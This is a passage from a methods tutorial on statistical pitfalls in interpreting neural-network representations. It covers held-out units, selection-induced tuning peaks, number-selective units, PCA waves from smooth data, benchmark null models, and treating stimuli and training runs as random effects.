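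Held-out sparse-autoencoder features are especially likely to share information with the features used to build the similarity space. The autoencoder computes every feature from the whole activation vector, so a held-out feature that reads a similar direction to a retained one is nearly a copy of it. The leak is worse if the analyst builds the space from the residual stream and then tests features computed from that same stream, because their responses are functions of the activations that placed the stimuli.

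### Which units to hold out

A random split of units usually leaves near-copies on both sides. To prevent this, the analyst can group units whose responses correlate strongly on the training stimuli and hold out whole groups. The analyst can also group units by architecture, for example by holding out all the units of one attention head (a component of a transformer that moves information between tokens). *Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* (2024) makes a similar distinction in mouse brains, with separate scores for predicting a held-out neuron from other neurons in the same brain region and for predicting it only from neurons in other regions.

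Grouping makes the test stricter, but it can also remove a real dimension from the map. Suppose 25 units follow brightness, 25 follow size, and the two properties are unrelated across the pictures. A random split keeps some units of each kind, so a two-dimensional map predicts the held-out units perfectly. If the analyst holds out all the brightness units, the map contains only size and the R² falls to about zero. Both results are right, since the random split shows that more units of the same kinds would fit the map, and the grouped split shows that the two kinds share no dimension.

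Taking the map from another training run removes any link through shared weights. But the stimuli can still influence the result, since brightness can dominate the activations in both runs. A failure is also still ambiguous, as in the earlier ring example.

| Units behind the map | Remaining link to the tested units | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random units from the same layer | Shared inputs and near-copies | Similar units in this layer follow the map |
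| Other groups in the same layer | Shared inputs | Different kinds of unit share the map's dimensions |
| Units from another training run | The stimuli, and usually the architecture and training data | Training tends to produce these dimensions again |

With several training runs, an analyst could also predict each run's coordinates from the other runs' maps, using new stimuli for the test. A dimension that no other run predicts is probably a peculiarity of one network. Dabholkar and Barak use a similar method to compare models of real recordings, where nobody knows the true hidden variables. They use each model's variables to predict those of every other model, and variables that the other models can't predict are probably superfluous.

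### What a sample of units shows about the layer

Holding out units means building the similarity space from only part of the layer, so the analyst also needs to know whether that part represents the whole. In *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024) show that a random sample of units can be used to estimate the layer's squared Euclidean distances. Each squared distance is a sum with one term per unit, so if m of p units are drawn at random, the sum of their terms multiplied by p/m equals the full squared distance on average.

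In one set of simulations, 100 stimuli varied along five dimensions, and a random rotation spread those dimensions across 1,024 neurons. A random sample of 50 neurons was enough to give distances between stimuli that correlated well with the true distances.

The result holds on average over many random samples, provided the responses have no measurement noise, which would inflate the distances. A single sample can be far off if a few units dominate. Suppose that one of 4,096 units contributes half of a squared distance. A random sample of 50 misses that unit almost 99 per cent of the time and gives about half the true value. If the sample includes the unit, it gives about 41 times the true value. The simulations avoided this problem because the rotation spread the variation over many neurons, whereas a residual stream often has a few dominant dimensions. Scaling the units to equal variance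 reduces the problem, but the distances then describe the scaled activations rather than the original ones.

The paper's *eLife* reviewers raised similar doubts, asking whether the results would hold for a geometry with more or fewer than five dimensions and noting that electrodes tend to pick up larger and more active neurons. Someone analyzing an artificial network can sample units at random, so this bias arises only if they first discard some units, such as those that rarely respond.

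Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte also consider channels that mix many neurons, as voxels do. If each channel adds up the neurons' responses with independent random weights w, the expected squared difference between patterns x and y, per channel, is

Var(w) · ‖x − y‖² + E(w)² · (Σxⱼ − Σyⱼ)².

The second term exaggerates differences in total activity. With 99 neurons and weights that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, it stretches distances tenfold along the direction of total activity. Subtracting each pattern's mean across channels removes the distortion on average. The reviewers objected that neighbouring voxels don't have independent weights, and that subtracting the mean may also hide a real change in overall activity. Averaging groups of network units before computing a map causes the same distortion.

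The guarantee for random samples does not apply to a grouped split, because the retained units are no longer a representative sample of the layer. To check how much this matters, the analyst can compare the RDM of the retained units with that of all units on the training stimuli. If the two differ substantially, new units that really are tuned to the full layer's map may still fail the test, because the retained units have a different geometry.

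## Patterns that selection and smoothness produce on their own

Papers on tuning usually report patterns besides R², such as an average tuning curve with a clear peak, preferred positions that cover the whole map, or a map in the shape of a ring. All of these can appear even when no unit is tuned to anything. The peak and the coverage can come from how the analyst picks and sorts the units, and the ring can arise simply because neighbouring stimuli are alike.

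### Peaks from alignment

Researchers often draw one average tuning curve for a whole population. They find the condition to which each unit responds most, shift the unit's curve so that this condition lies in the middle, and average the shifted curves.

Suppose a network is shown edges at eight angles, and each unit's eight responses are independent, normally distributed random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the eight is 1.42 on average. All eight add up to zero on average, so the other seven have a mean of −1.42/7, or −0.20. Aligning the units' curves at their largest responses and averaging them therefore gives a peak at 1.42 and a flat floor at −0.20. Adding more units doesn't lower the peak, but it shrinks the error bars, which makes the peak look more convincing. Adding more angles raises the peak, to 1.77 with 16 angles.

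The remedy is to find each unit's preferred angle with one set of pictures and plot its tuning curve with another. If the network sees 20 pictures at each angle, the analyst can use ten for the first step and the other ten for the second. The expected curve for the random units is then flat at zero. A unit with a real preference keeps its peak, though the average peak will be somewhat too low if the first ten pictures sometimes give the wrong preferred angle.

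Even a peak that survives this split doesn't by itself show tuning to angle. A unit might have a fixed but arbitrary response to each angle, unrelated to its responses to neighbouring angles. The second set of pictures would then reproduce the peak, again above a flat baseline. Tuning to an ordered property also requires the response to fall off gradually, so the analyst should use the second set to check whether angles near the preferred one get higher responses than distant angles.

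The same effect appears whenever researchers group units by a noisy measurement and then plot that measurement. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a study in which a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so the researchers split the neurons by baseline activity and find that the groups change differently. If the measurements are pure noise, the neurons above the baseline mean start an average of 0.80 standard deviations above it and fall back to the mean at the next measurement, while the others rise by the same amount.

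Choosing units by the strength of their tuning makes the problem worse. Keeping only the 5 per cent of random units with the highest peaks roughly doubles the aligned peak, to about 2.8 standard deviations. The analyst must therefore choose both the units and their peaks from one set of exemplars and make the plot from the others.

### Preferences that seem to tile the space

A related claim is that the units' preferred positions *tile* the space, or together cover all of it. The usual evidence is a plot in which each row shows one unit's responses and the rows are sorted by preferred condition, producing a bright diagonal band. Random units produce the same band, because sorting puts each row's maximum on the diagonal. With 800 random units and eight angles, about 100 units will prefer each angle, so even coverage is expected by chance.

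The band disappears if the analyst sorts the rows by one set of exemplars and plots the other. The analyst can also measure the fraction of units that have the same preferred angle in both sets, which is one in eight for random units.

Uneven coverage can be misleading too. A unit whose response rises or falls steadily over the tested range has its maximum at one end, so units without a preferred value pile up at the two ends. Testing a wider range identifies these units, because their apparent preferred value moves to the new end of the range.

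### Number-selective units

The debate over number-selective units in image networks involves all of these problems. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to classify photographs and then tested it on 336 pictures of one to 30 items. The pictures covered 16 numbers and came in three sets. One set had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the third used varied shapes inside an outline of constant area.

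Nasr and colleagues counted a unit as number-selective if its responses differed between numbers at p < 0.01, with no significant difference between the three sets of pictures and no significant interaction between number and set. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer that they recorded, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) passed. They then averaged the tuning curves of units with the same preferred number, apparently using responses to the same pictures that they had used to select the units. The average curves peaked at the preferred number and fell off gradually on both sides, much like those of neurons in monkeys.

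Selection from pure noise can't explain this result. About 1 per cent of random units, or some 370, would pass the test, and their aligned curves would be flat away from the peak. The units must have responded to something that changes gradually with the number of items. It is still unclear whether they responded to number itself, and whether the network had to learn this response.

Nasr and colleagues did test the selected units on new pictures. They trained a small second network to judge from the units' responses whether two pictures showed the same number of dots. It was right for 81 per cent of new pairs, where chance was 50 per cent. This shows that the units together carry information about number, but not that each unit keeps its preferred number. Another of their analyses comes closer to showing the latter. During the matching task, the units' average response to their preferred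 number was 9 per cent lower when the network answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the selection with more pictures. Nasr and colleagues had used seven for each combination of number and set. The share of number-selective units fell to about 2 per cent with 20 pictures and to zero with 80. Zhang and Wu conclude that the original finding came from using too few pictures for so many units.

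The finding of zero doesn't quite support that explanation. Units that ignored the pictures would still pass at a rate of about 1 per cent, however many pictures or units there were. A fall to zero means that nearly all the units also respond to the differences between the sets. With 80 pictures per combination, the test can detect even a tiny effect of dot size or shape, and any such effect disqualifies a unit. This standard is strict, but units can meet it. Zhang and Wu also trained a network to name the number of dots, and about 60 per cent of its units passed with 100 pictures per combination. This suggests that number influences many units in the photograph network, but hardly any respond to number alone.

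Even the network trained on number generalized less well than its units' tuning curves suggested. When Zhang and Wu increased the variation in object size by half, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 per cent, although accuracy remained high for up to four objects.

They also found that in an untrained network with random weights, 12.8 per cent of the units passed the original test, more than in the trained network. The average curves of these units also resembled those of monkey neurons. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, reached the same finding using a different method. They shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, which destroys what the network has learned but keeps the sizes of the weights.

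Zhang and Wu treat the number-tuned units in untrained networks as proof that the analysis was flawed, whereas Jang and colleagues see them as a possible origin of the number sense in newborn animals. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also accepts that such units arise without training. Under either interpretation, learning to recognise objects does not create the units. The result may be different for photographs of real scenes, since *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that a trained AlexNet differs from an untrained one and attributes the difference to experience with pictures.

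A unit can peak at an intermediate number without any learning if it adds an input that rises with number to one that falls. For example, if the rising input is √n and the falling one is −n/8, their sum is largest at n = 16. This may not fully explain such peaks, because Nasr and colleagues found that removing the units that only rose or fell with number left the tuning of the others much the same.

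The preferred numbers in the 2019 study also cluster at the extremes, with 1,110 units preferring one dot, 133 preferring 30, and only 19 preferring 22. Nasr and colleagues note that some units they had classified as tuned to one or 30 actually had responses that steadily fell or rose with the number of dots.

*Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* checked whether preferred numbers in the human brain depended on the range tested. It estimated the preferred number at each spot once from displays of one to seven items and once from displays of one to 64. The two estimates correlated strongly, and the typical preference was only about 3.6 per cent higher with the wider range. If a response had simply kept rising with number, its peak would have moved from seven to 64. The study kept only spots whose preferred number fell inside the tested range and whose fit explained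 more than 30 per cent of the variance, so the result applies to the clearly tuned spots and not to the whole region.

### Why smooth data give waves, arches and loops

The number-selective units had gradual tuning curves because pictures of 24 and 26 dots look alike. The same smoothness also affects the similarity space. When stimuli have an order and neighbouring stimuli produce similar responses, the principal components tend to look like waves, regardless of how individual units are tuned.

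Suppose a network has 12 units, and each has an activation of 1 for two neighbouring months of the year and 0 for the other ten. One unit responds to January and February, the next to February and March, and so on round to December and January. Each month then activates two units and shares one of them with each neighbouring month. The distance between the activations for neighbouring months is √2, and the distance for any other two months is 2, so January is as far from March as it is from July.

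PCA nevertheless places the months on a perfect circle, in calendar order, with July twice as far from January as March is. To see why, consider the inner products between the months' response patterns, before centring. Each month has an inner product of 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbour and 0 with the rest. Now take a wave that goes through *m* cycles a year, with the value cos(30°·mi) in month i. Multiplying the table of inner products by this wave gives, for month i,

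2cos(30°·mi) + cos(30°·m(i − 1)) + cos(30°·m(i + 1)) = (2 + 2cos(30°·m)) · cos(30°·mi).

Multiplying the similarity matrix by a wave gives the same wave at a different height, so the wave is an eigenvector and the factor that scales it is its eigenvalue. Centring removes the constant wave, m = 0. The eigenvalue is 3.73 for one cycle a year, 3 for two cycles and 2 for three, so the slowest remaining wave comes first. The sine and cosine versions of that wave have the same eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other gives the circle. These two components account for 37 per cent of the variance. Someone who looked only at the map might report that the network represents the year as a cycle, although every unit responds to just two months.

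The argument holds as long as the similarity of two stimuli depends on how far apart they are in the order. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere. The eigenvalues in that result are also related to a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves.

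If the sequence has two ends, like years in history, the slowest wave is half a cycle and runs steadily from one end to the other. The next is a full cycle, which has the same value at both ends and the opposite value in the middle. Plotted against each other, they form an arch. Writing t for the position in the sequence, from 0 to 1, the two waves are often close to cos(πt) and cos(2πt), and since

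cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1,

the arch is then a parabola. Later components add faster waves, which appear as ripples when the analyst plots them.

Small shifts between units have a similar effect. The *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* paper considers neurons that all produce the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but at slightly different times. If neuron i has a strength aᵢ and a time shift τᵢ, its response is

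aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

There is only one signal, but the shifts add a second pattern, z′, which is the slope of the bell and has one rise and one dip. Larger shifts add a third pattern, the curvature of the bell. In the paper's own data on decisions, the second and third components likewise closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The paper concludes that these components are probably artefacts of pooling neurons from separate recording sessions. Tuning curves that differ slightly in position along a map would produce the same components.

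Such waves appear whenever PCA is applied to places whose similarity declines with distance, so they are weak evidence for any particular migration. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues, who used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, read the gradients and waves on their maps as traces of particular migrations. Shinn has written about the same problem in neuroscience. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that methods such as PCA optimise particular statistical features of the data, and that the result need not match the most intuitive explanation.

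### Why held-out data do not remove the shapes

The splits in the previous sections guard against patterns that exist only in the sample at hand, but not against smoothness, because the next sample will be smooth too.

A *random walk* shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network has many units and sees a sequence of 100 stimuli. Each unit's response to a stimulus is its response to the previous one plus an independent random step. The units have nothing in common except that they change gradually. PCA then gives almost exactly the half-cycle waves, and component m holds a share of the variance close to

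6 / (π²m²).

The first component explains 61 per cent of the variance and the second explains 15 per cent. Linear tuning functions on a two-dimensional map therefore have a weighted average R² of about 76 per cent, by the derivation for PCA coordinates.

The double split barely lowers this score. With every fifth stimulus and a fifth of the units held out, the R² on new units and new stimuli is still about three-quarters. The new units follow different random walks, but slow waves fit any random walk well, and the held-out stimuli lie between training stimuli. Holding out the last fifth of the sequence instead would reduce the score only to roughly half, because most units have already drifted from their training mean by then and the map records where they were.

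This high score is correct, because the new units do change gradually along the sequence and the map does recover the order of the stimuli. But the score is not evidence that the network has built a special code for the sequence, or that the arch reflects anything more than the similarity of neighbouring stimuli.

### What each null comparison rules out

To judge such a claim, the analyst needs data that are as smooth as the real data but lack the claimed structure. Null comparisons keep different properties of the real data, so each rules out a different explanation.

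| Null comparison | What it keeps | What a clear difference from it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled stimulus labels | The responses and the map | A chance match between the map and a named property |
| Each unit's responses shuffled separately | Each unit's range of responses | Chance correlations between units |
| Smooth random responses | The order and the similarity of neighbours | A shape that smoothness alone produces |
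| Random rotation of the units | Every distance between stimuli | A fit that follows from the map alone |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the stimuli | A pattern that arises without training |
| The inputs alone | The statistics of the stimuli | A pattern already present in the inputs |

Shuffling the stimulus labels, the most familiar of these, doesn't change how well tuning functions fit a PCA map, because neither the map nor the fit uses the labels. Shuffling matters only when the analyst compares the map with a property such as number or date.

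Shuffling each unit's responses separately changes the fit, but it also destroys the smoothness. The random walks' R² of 76 per cent would be far higher than that of the shuffled data, but the difference would show only that the responses are smooth.

A fairer comparison for an ordered set of stimuli uses random responses that are as smooth as the real ones. The analyst estimates how the covariance between responses to two stimuli declines with their distance in the order, draws random responses with that covariance for the same number of units, and repeats the whole analysis on many such draws. If the real and random maps are both arches, the arch needs no further explanation. A departure from the arch, such as a sharp corner at one stimulus, could still be a finding.

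The analyst can instead generate random data that match the covariance between every pair of stimuli exactly, but this is useful for testing claims about single units, not the map. The PCA map depends only on those covariances, so the random data would have the same map, apart from sampling error, whatever its shape, and no map could pass the test. An easy way to run the test is to multiply the centred activation matrix by a random orthogonal matrix. This random rotation keeps the map but turns each unit into a random mixture of all the units.

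In the months example, a narrow Gaussian centred between January and February fits the first unit almost perfectly, and Gaussians with other centres fit the other 11 equally well. Random mixtures of these units respond irregularly around the year, so Gaussians fit them less well. This difference lets the analyst say that the original units are tuned to positions on the circle, even though the circle itself was to be expected. In a real network, many units never give negative responses but their mixtures do, so some of the difference may come from this limit rather than from tuning. Applying the same limit to the mixtures would no longer preserve the distances exactly.

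Comparing the trained network with an untrained one that has the same architecture and sees the same stimuli tests whether training matters. Number-selective units also appeared in the untrained network. The result can depend on how the analyst sets the random weights, and shuffling the trained weights, as Jang and colleagues did, preserves more of the trained network than drawing new weights. The last comparison in the table leaves out the network and runs the analysis on the pixels or on word counts. If the ring or the arch already appears in those data, the network may only have preserved it.

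### Testing discoveries against what is already known

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, gives a general reason for choosing the more demanding comparisons. He defines a circular analysis as one that accepts a model because it passed a test it would almost always pass. An analysis can be circular by fitting noise or by explaining something already known a second time under a new name. He calls the second a circular analysis of knowledge.

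Rubinov's example is an imaginary property called "cosmicity", the resemblance of a system to the universe. Brains have a lot of it, since brains and the universe both consist of billions of nested, interacting parts spread out in space. A researcher who compares real brains with random networks that lack this known structure will find significant cosmicity almost every time. The result adds nothing, because the brain's known structure already accounts for it. Rubinov calls such a random network a *strawman model* and proposes testing against a *benchmark model*, which includes everything important already known about the phenomenon.

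In Rubinov's test, the researcher computes the new property on the real data and on many random data sets that match all the known features but are otherwise as random as possible, then checks whether the real value stands out. For a map of ordered stimuli, smooth random responses are closer to a benchmark than separately shuffled responses, which are a strawman. Rubinov estimates that circular analyses of knowledge have affected more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies in about a decade.

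Deciding what counts as known is difficult. Rubinov concedes that neuroscientists have no agreed benchmark model even for vision, and that one phenomenon may have several competing benchmarks. An analyst should therefore say which features the random data match, since a reader may know of another feature that could explain the result.

### A benchmark for language models

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed candidate for such a benchmark for words that name times and places. The researchers start from how often two words appear near each other in text. They observe that for pairs of months, this frequency depends mainly on the interval between the months, so March and April appear near each other about as often as September and October do. They call this *translation symmetry*.

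Word embedding models, which represent each word by a list of numbers, learn only from such counts. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. An embedding then approximately reproduces the largest eigenvectors of the table with entries

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero for two words that occur together only as often as chance predicts. Under translation symmetry, the part of the table for the months has the same form as the table of inner products for the 12 imaginary units, with each row a shifted copy of the row above. Its eigenvectors are again waves, and the months form a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples.

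Karkada and colleagues also predict the size of the waves. They find that the association between two dates declines roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If σ is the distance over which it falls by a factor of e, on a scale where the whole cycle has length 2, a wave with m cycles has an amplitude close to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²m²)).

Waves with more cycles a year always have less variance. With a σ of 1, or six months, waves with one cycle a year have three to four times the variance of waves with two. The predicted curves match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models.

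Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts of months occurring together from a table of 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The order can still be recovered from other seasonal words, because "ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. An analyst who builds a comparison from the inputs should therefore use the counts for the whole vocabulary, not only for the words on the map.

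An analyst who finds a circle of months in a language model now has to show what the model adds to the word co-occurrence counts. One possibility is its use of context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular as the activations pass through the layers. Karkada and colleagues derived their theory for word embeddings and acknowledge that it doesn't explain this adaptation.

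A network may still use a shape that a null comparison predicts. For example, the statistics of text can explain how a circle of months arises, and the network may then use the circle to work out which month comes five months after November. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use such geometry to add in cycles and, with the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, to decide where to break a line. Neither a good fit of tuning functions nor a failure to beat the null shows whether the network uses the shape. To test that, researchers have to change the activations, for example by moving the representation of one month to another place on the circle, and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

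## Treating the stimuli as a sample

Even if a tuning-function score holds up on new stimuli and beats a demanding null comparison, it still comes from one set of stimuli, and another set would have given a different score. Cross-validation removes the advantage of testing on the training data, but it doesn't show how much the score would change from set to set.

Suppose an analyst tests tuning functions on 20 photographs from a collection in which one photograph in ten is a night scene. The map comes mostly from daylight scenes, so the average squared error is 2.4 times a unit's variance for night scenes and 0.4 times for the others. With two night scenes among the 20, R² is 40 per cent. About one sample in eight contains no night scenes, and R² is then 60 per cent. About one in eight contains four or more, and R² is then 20 per cent or less. The predictions are poor on the same photographs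 for all the units, so averaging over thousands of units doesn't make the score any steadier.

The spread of scores across cross-validation rounds is only a rough guide to this uncertainty. In five-fold cross-validation, any two rounds share three-quarters of their training stimuli, so their scores aren't independent.

### From words to brain scans

Researchers who study language met this problem first. In a typical experiment, participants read ten nouns and ten verbs, and the researcher averages each participant's reading times for each kind of word. A test across participants shows whether the difference would hold for other people reading the same 20 words. If the ten nouns happen to be slightly easier than most nouns, every participant will tend to read them faster, and the researcher may mistake a difference between these 20 words for a difference between nouns and verbs in general.

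A *random effect* is a factor whose observed levels the analyst treats as a sample from a larger population, whereas conclusions about a *fixed effect* apply only to the levels in the experiment. Researchers had treated participants as random and words as fixed, and then drawn conclusions about words in general. Herbert Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. According to Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, Coleman described the problem and proposed a suitable model in 1964, but psycholinguists were not persuaded until Clark's 1973 paper.

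Clark's remedy combines two tests. The first, F₁, averages over words and tests across participants. The second, F₂, averages over participants and tests across words. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂),

which is always smaller than either of the two. If F₁ is 8 and F₂ is 4, for example, min F′ is 2.7. Schuurman (2011) gives an example in which an effect was significant across participants and nearly so across items, but had a p-value of 0.195 with min F′. In the simulations of Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, either test alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when the items differ little from one another.

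Brain-imaging researchers were slower to treat stimuli as a sample. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, examined 100 randomly chosen experiments and found that 63 had used several stimuli in a way that clearly called for generalizing to other stimuli. They knew of no experimental study in the field that had treated both participants and stimuli as random effects.

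Westfall and colleagues then reanalysed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. The usual model assumes that all the faces in a category have the same effect on a given person. They added a separate effect for each stimulus, shared by all participants, and compared the z-scores (the estimated difference divided by its uncertainty) from the two models.

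| Comparison | Stimuli fixed | Stimuli random |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala, faces against shapes | z = 26 | z = 2.8 |
| Amygdala, angry against fearful faces | z = 3.3 | z = 0.7 |
| Regions with z above 3, faces against shapes | 59 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Regions with z above 3, angry against fearful faces | 27 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The estimated differences in the amygdala hardly changed, but their uncertainty grew. Even the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces, no longer showed a significant difference between faces and shapes. Its responses varied widely from face to face, so 20 faces and three shapes gave an imprecise estimate of the difference between the categories.

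Some of this drop may be due to presentation order. Many of the data sets presented the stimuli in the same order to everyone, and Westfall and colleagues acknowledge that order effects then look like stimulus effects. But their other comparisons support the main explanation. Treating the stimuli as random lowered the average z-score by only 4 per cent in a task that drew arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, compared with 45 per cent in a language task that gave nearly everyone the same six stimuli.

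### Why more units don't help

With a network, the units take the place of the participants. Let yᵢⱼ be any measurement on stimulus i and unit j. The *crossed model* divides it into four parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

The analyst wants to estimate the mean μ. The stimulus effect sᵢ raises or lowers the value of every unit for stimulus i, the unit effect uⱼ raises or lowers the value of unit j for every stimulus, and the interaction eᵢⱼ changes only the value of unit j for stimulus i.

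For tuning functions, a useful y is the *gain*, the squared error of guessing the unit's training mean minus the squared error of the tuning function. Dividing the sum of the gains by the summed squared errors of guessing the mean gives R². A night scene that every unit's tuning function predicts badly then has a strongly negative sᵢ.

If the effects are independent and have variances σₛ², σᵤ² and σₑ², the average over n stimuli and p units has the variance

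σₛ²/n + σᵤ²/p + σₑ²/(np).

The standard error is the square root of this. Treating the stimuli as fixed omits the first term, and treating the units as fixed omits the second. The results below are for 20 stimuli, 4,096 units and all three variances equal to 1.

| Treated as a sample | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Units only | 1/4,096 + 1/81,920 | 0.016 |
| Stimuli only | 1/20 + 1/81,920 | 0.224 |
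| Stimuli and units | 1/20 + 1/4,096 + 1/81,920 | 0.224 |

Treating the stimuli as random makes the standard error 14 times larger. Adding more units can't reduce the first term, so even an infinitely wide layer would have a standard error of 0.224. Using 80 stimuli instead of 20 would halve it. (Units in a layer also depend on one another, so even the 0.016 is usually too small.)

Frossard and Renaud imagine many laboratories that ignore the stimulus term in their analyses. Each laboratory chooses its own pictures and compares reactions to pictures whose file size is an odd number of bytes with reactions to those whose file size is even. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory would find a significant difference, because the two groups of pictures always differ slightly in difficulty by chance. Half of the laboratories would find a difference in one direction and half in the other.

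The same would happen in a network. Suppose ten of the 20 pictures have odd file sizes and ten have even ones, and the analyst tests the difference between the two groups across the 4,096 units. In the crossed model with all variances equal to 1, about 98 per cent of picture sets would give a difference significant at the 5 per cent level. A comparison between two regions of a similarity space carries the same risk if each region contains only a few stimuli.

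### Which factors are random

Westfall and colleagues treat a factor as random if the experiment includes only some of the levels that the researcher could have used. If a study of single-digit numbers shows all ten digits, there are no others to generalise to, so the digits are fixed. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, by Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, gives a similar example, an earlier study of finger movements that included all five fingers.

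A set of stimuli can be complete in one respect and a sample in another. The 12 months are a complete set, but if an analyst records activations for each month in 20 sentences, the sentences are a sample. In a study of dot pictures, the experimenter chooses the number of dots from a scale, much like the dose of a drug, which Westfall and colleagues would treat as fixed. The arrangements of the dots are a sample. The analyst needs enough arrangements because the usual claim is about seven dots in general, not particular pictures of seven dots.

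Units are easier to handle than stimuli because an analyst can often record every unit in a layer, and a claim about that layer then needs no generalisation to other units. The units are a sample if the analyst records only some of them or makes a claim about the features that another sparse autoencoder would find.

Training runs are usually random, because a claim about networks "trained in this way" covers all the random starting points that the researcher didn't try. A single run gives no information about how much the score varies between runs, however many units or stimuli the analyst adds. If R runs see the same n stimuli, the variance of the average score is roughly

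σₛ²/n + σᵣ²/R + σₛᵣ²/(nR),

where σᵣ² is the variance between runs and σₛᵣ² is the variance of the interaction between stimuli and runs. With one run, the middle term remains at its full size.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates the same mistake with two rats, each measured ten times, from a population with a true mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean. Averaging the measurements for each rat first gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. More measurements would improve the estimate for each rat but add no information about the population of rats. The same applies to two training runs with thousands of units each.

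A few more training runs help a great deal. Suppose five runs have held-out R² scores of 38, 44, 41, 29 and 48 per cent on the same stimuli. The mean is 40 per cent, the standard deviation is 7.2 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is about 31 to 49 per cent. This interval accounts for variation between training runs, but only on these stimuli. To generalise to other stimuli as well, the analyst has to include variation between both runs and stimuli.

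### Stimuli that nobody drew at random

Researchers rarely draw stimuli at random. They choose clear photographs, common words, or sentences that fit a template, so statistics for random samples may not apply.

Westfall and colleagues and Frossard and Renaud both reply that calling a factor random means that other stimuli would have served equally well and that the conclusion is meant to cover them, whether or not anyone drew its levels at random. Researchers routinely treat participants as a sample, too, without drawing them at random from the whole population.

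This reply gives a convincing reason not to treat the stimuli as fixed, since doing so would ignore the uncertainty that comes from selecting them. But it doesn't settle which population the conclusion covers. If a researcher has picked 20 typical, well-lit photographs of dogs, the standard error describes how results would vary across sets chosen in the same way. Dogs photographed at night could still give a very different result. The selected photographs also vary less than dog photographs in general, so the standard error will probably be too small for a claim about all dog photographs.

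Raaijmakers and colleagues, whose argument Schuurman summarises, object that Clark's criticism assumes researchers sample the items in each condition independently. In practice, researchers often match the items, for example by pairing each noun with a verb of the same length and frequency, or counterbalance them so that each item appears in every condition across participants. Both methods remove much of the accidental difference between conditions, and Raaijmakers and colleagues consider a test across participants sufficient if the researcher has matched or counterbalanced the items carefully.

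The argument works for comparisons between conditions to the extent that the stimulus effects cancel. If the same 20 nouns appear in two sentence templates, a noun that raises all the activations raises them in both. But a template may affect some nouns more than others, and that difference doesn't cancel. Matching doesn't help with the average score of a set of tuning functions, because there is no second condition to compare it with. When stimuli come in matched pairs, the analyst can treat each pair as one stimulus, as Frossard and Renaud do in an example from a priming experiment where children see one picture and then name another.

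### Resampling both factors

The crossed model gives a simple formula for averages, but many scores aren't averages over stimuli. A single stimulus has no RDM, for example, because each entry in an RDM compares two stimuli. Schütt and colleagues therefore use the *bootstrap*, which estimates how a result would vary across repeated experiments by drawing new samples from the existing data.

Their method tests how well a model's RDM predicts the RDMs of several subjects. To imitate a new set of 20 stimuli, it draws 20 times from the original set with replacement, so some stimuli appear more than once and others not at all. It builds the RDMs for this *resample*, scores the models again and repeats this many times. The variance of the scores across resamples estimates the variance across stimulus sets. Resampling subjects in the same way estimates the variance across subjects.

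When a resample repeats a stimulus, the distance between the copies is zero in the data and in every model, so including these RDM entries would inflate every model's fit. With 20 stimuli, a resample contains on average 9.5 such pairs among its 190. Schütt and colleagues leave these pairs out of the comparison.

Copies can also leak across a cross-validation split. If an analyst draws 100 stimuli with replacement and then assigns the draws to five folds at random, about 55 per cent of the test stimuli will have a copy in the training set. Assigning the original stimuli to folds prevents this, because all copies of a stimulus then stay in the same fold.

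Resampling stimuli and subjects together exaggerates the variance. Let σₛ² be the variance that stimulus sampling contributes to the score, σ_b² the variance from subject sampling, and σₑ² the variance from measurement noise and from the interaction between stimuli and subjects. Resampling only the stimuli gives about σₛ² + σₑ², because each stimulus brings its noise with it. Resampling only the subjects gives about σ_b² + σₑ². Resampling both counts the last part three times:

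σₛ² + σ_b² + 3σₑ².

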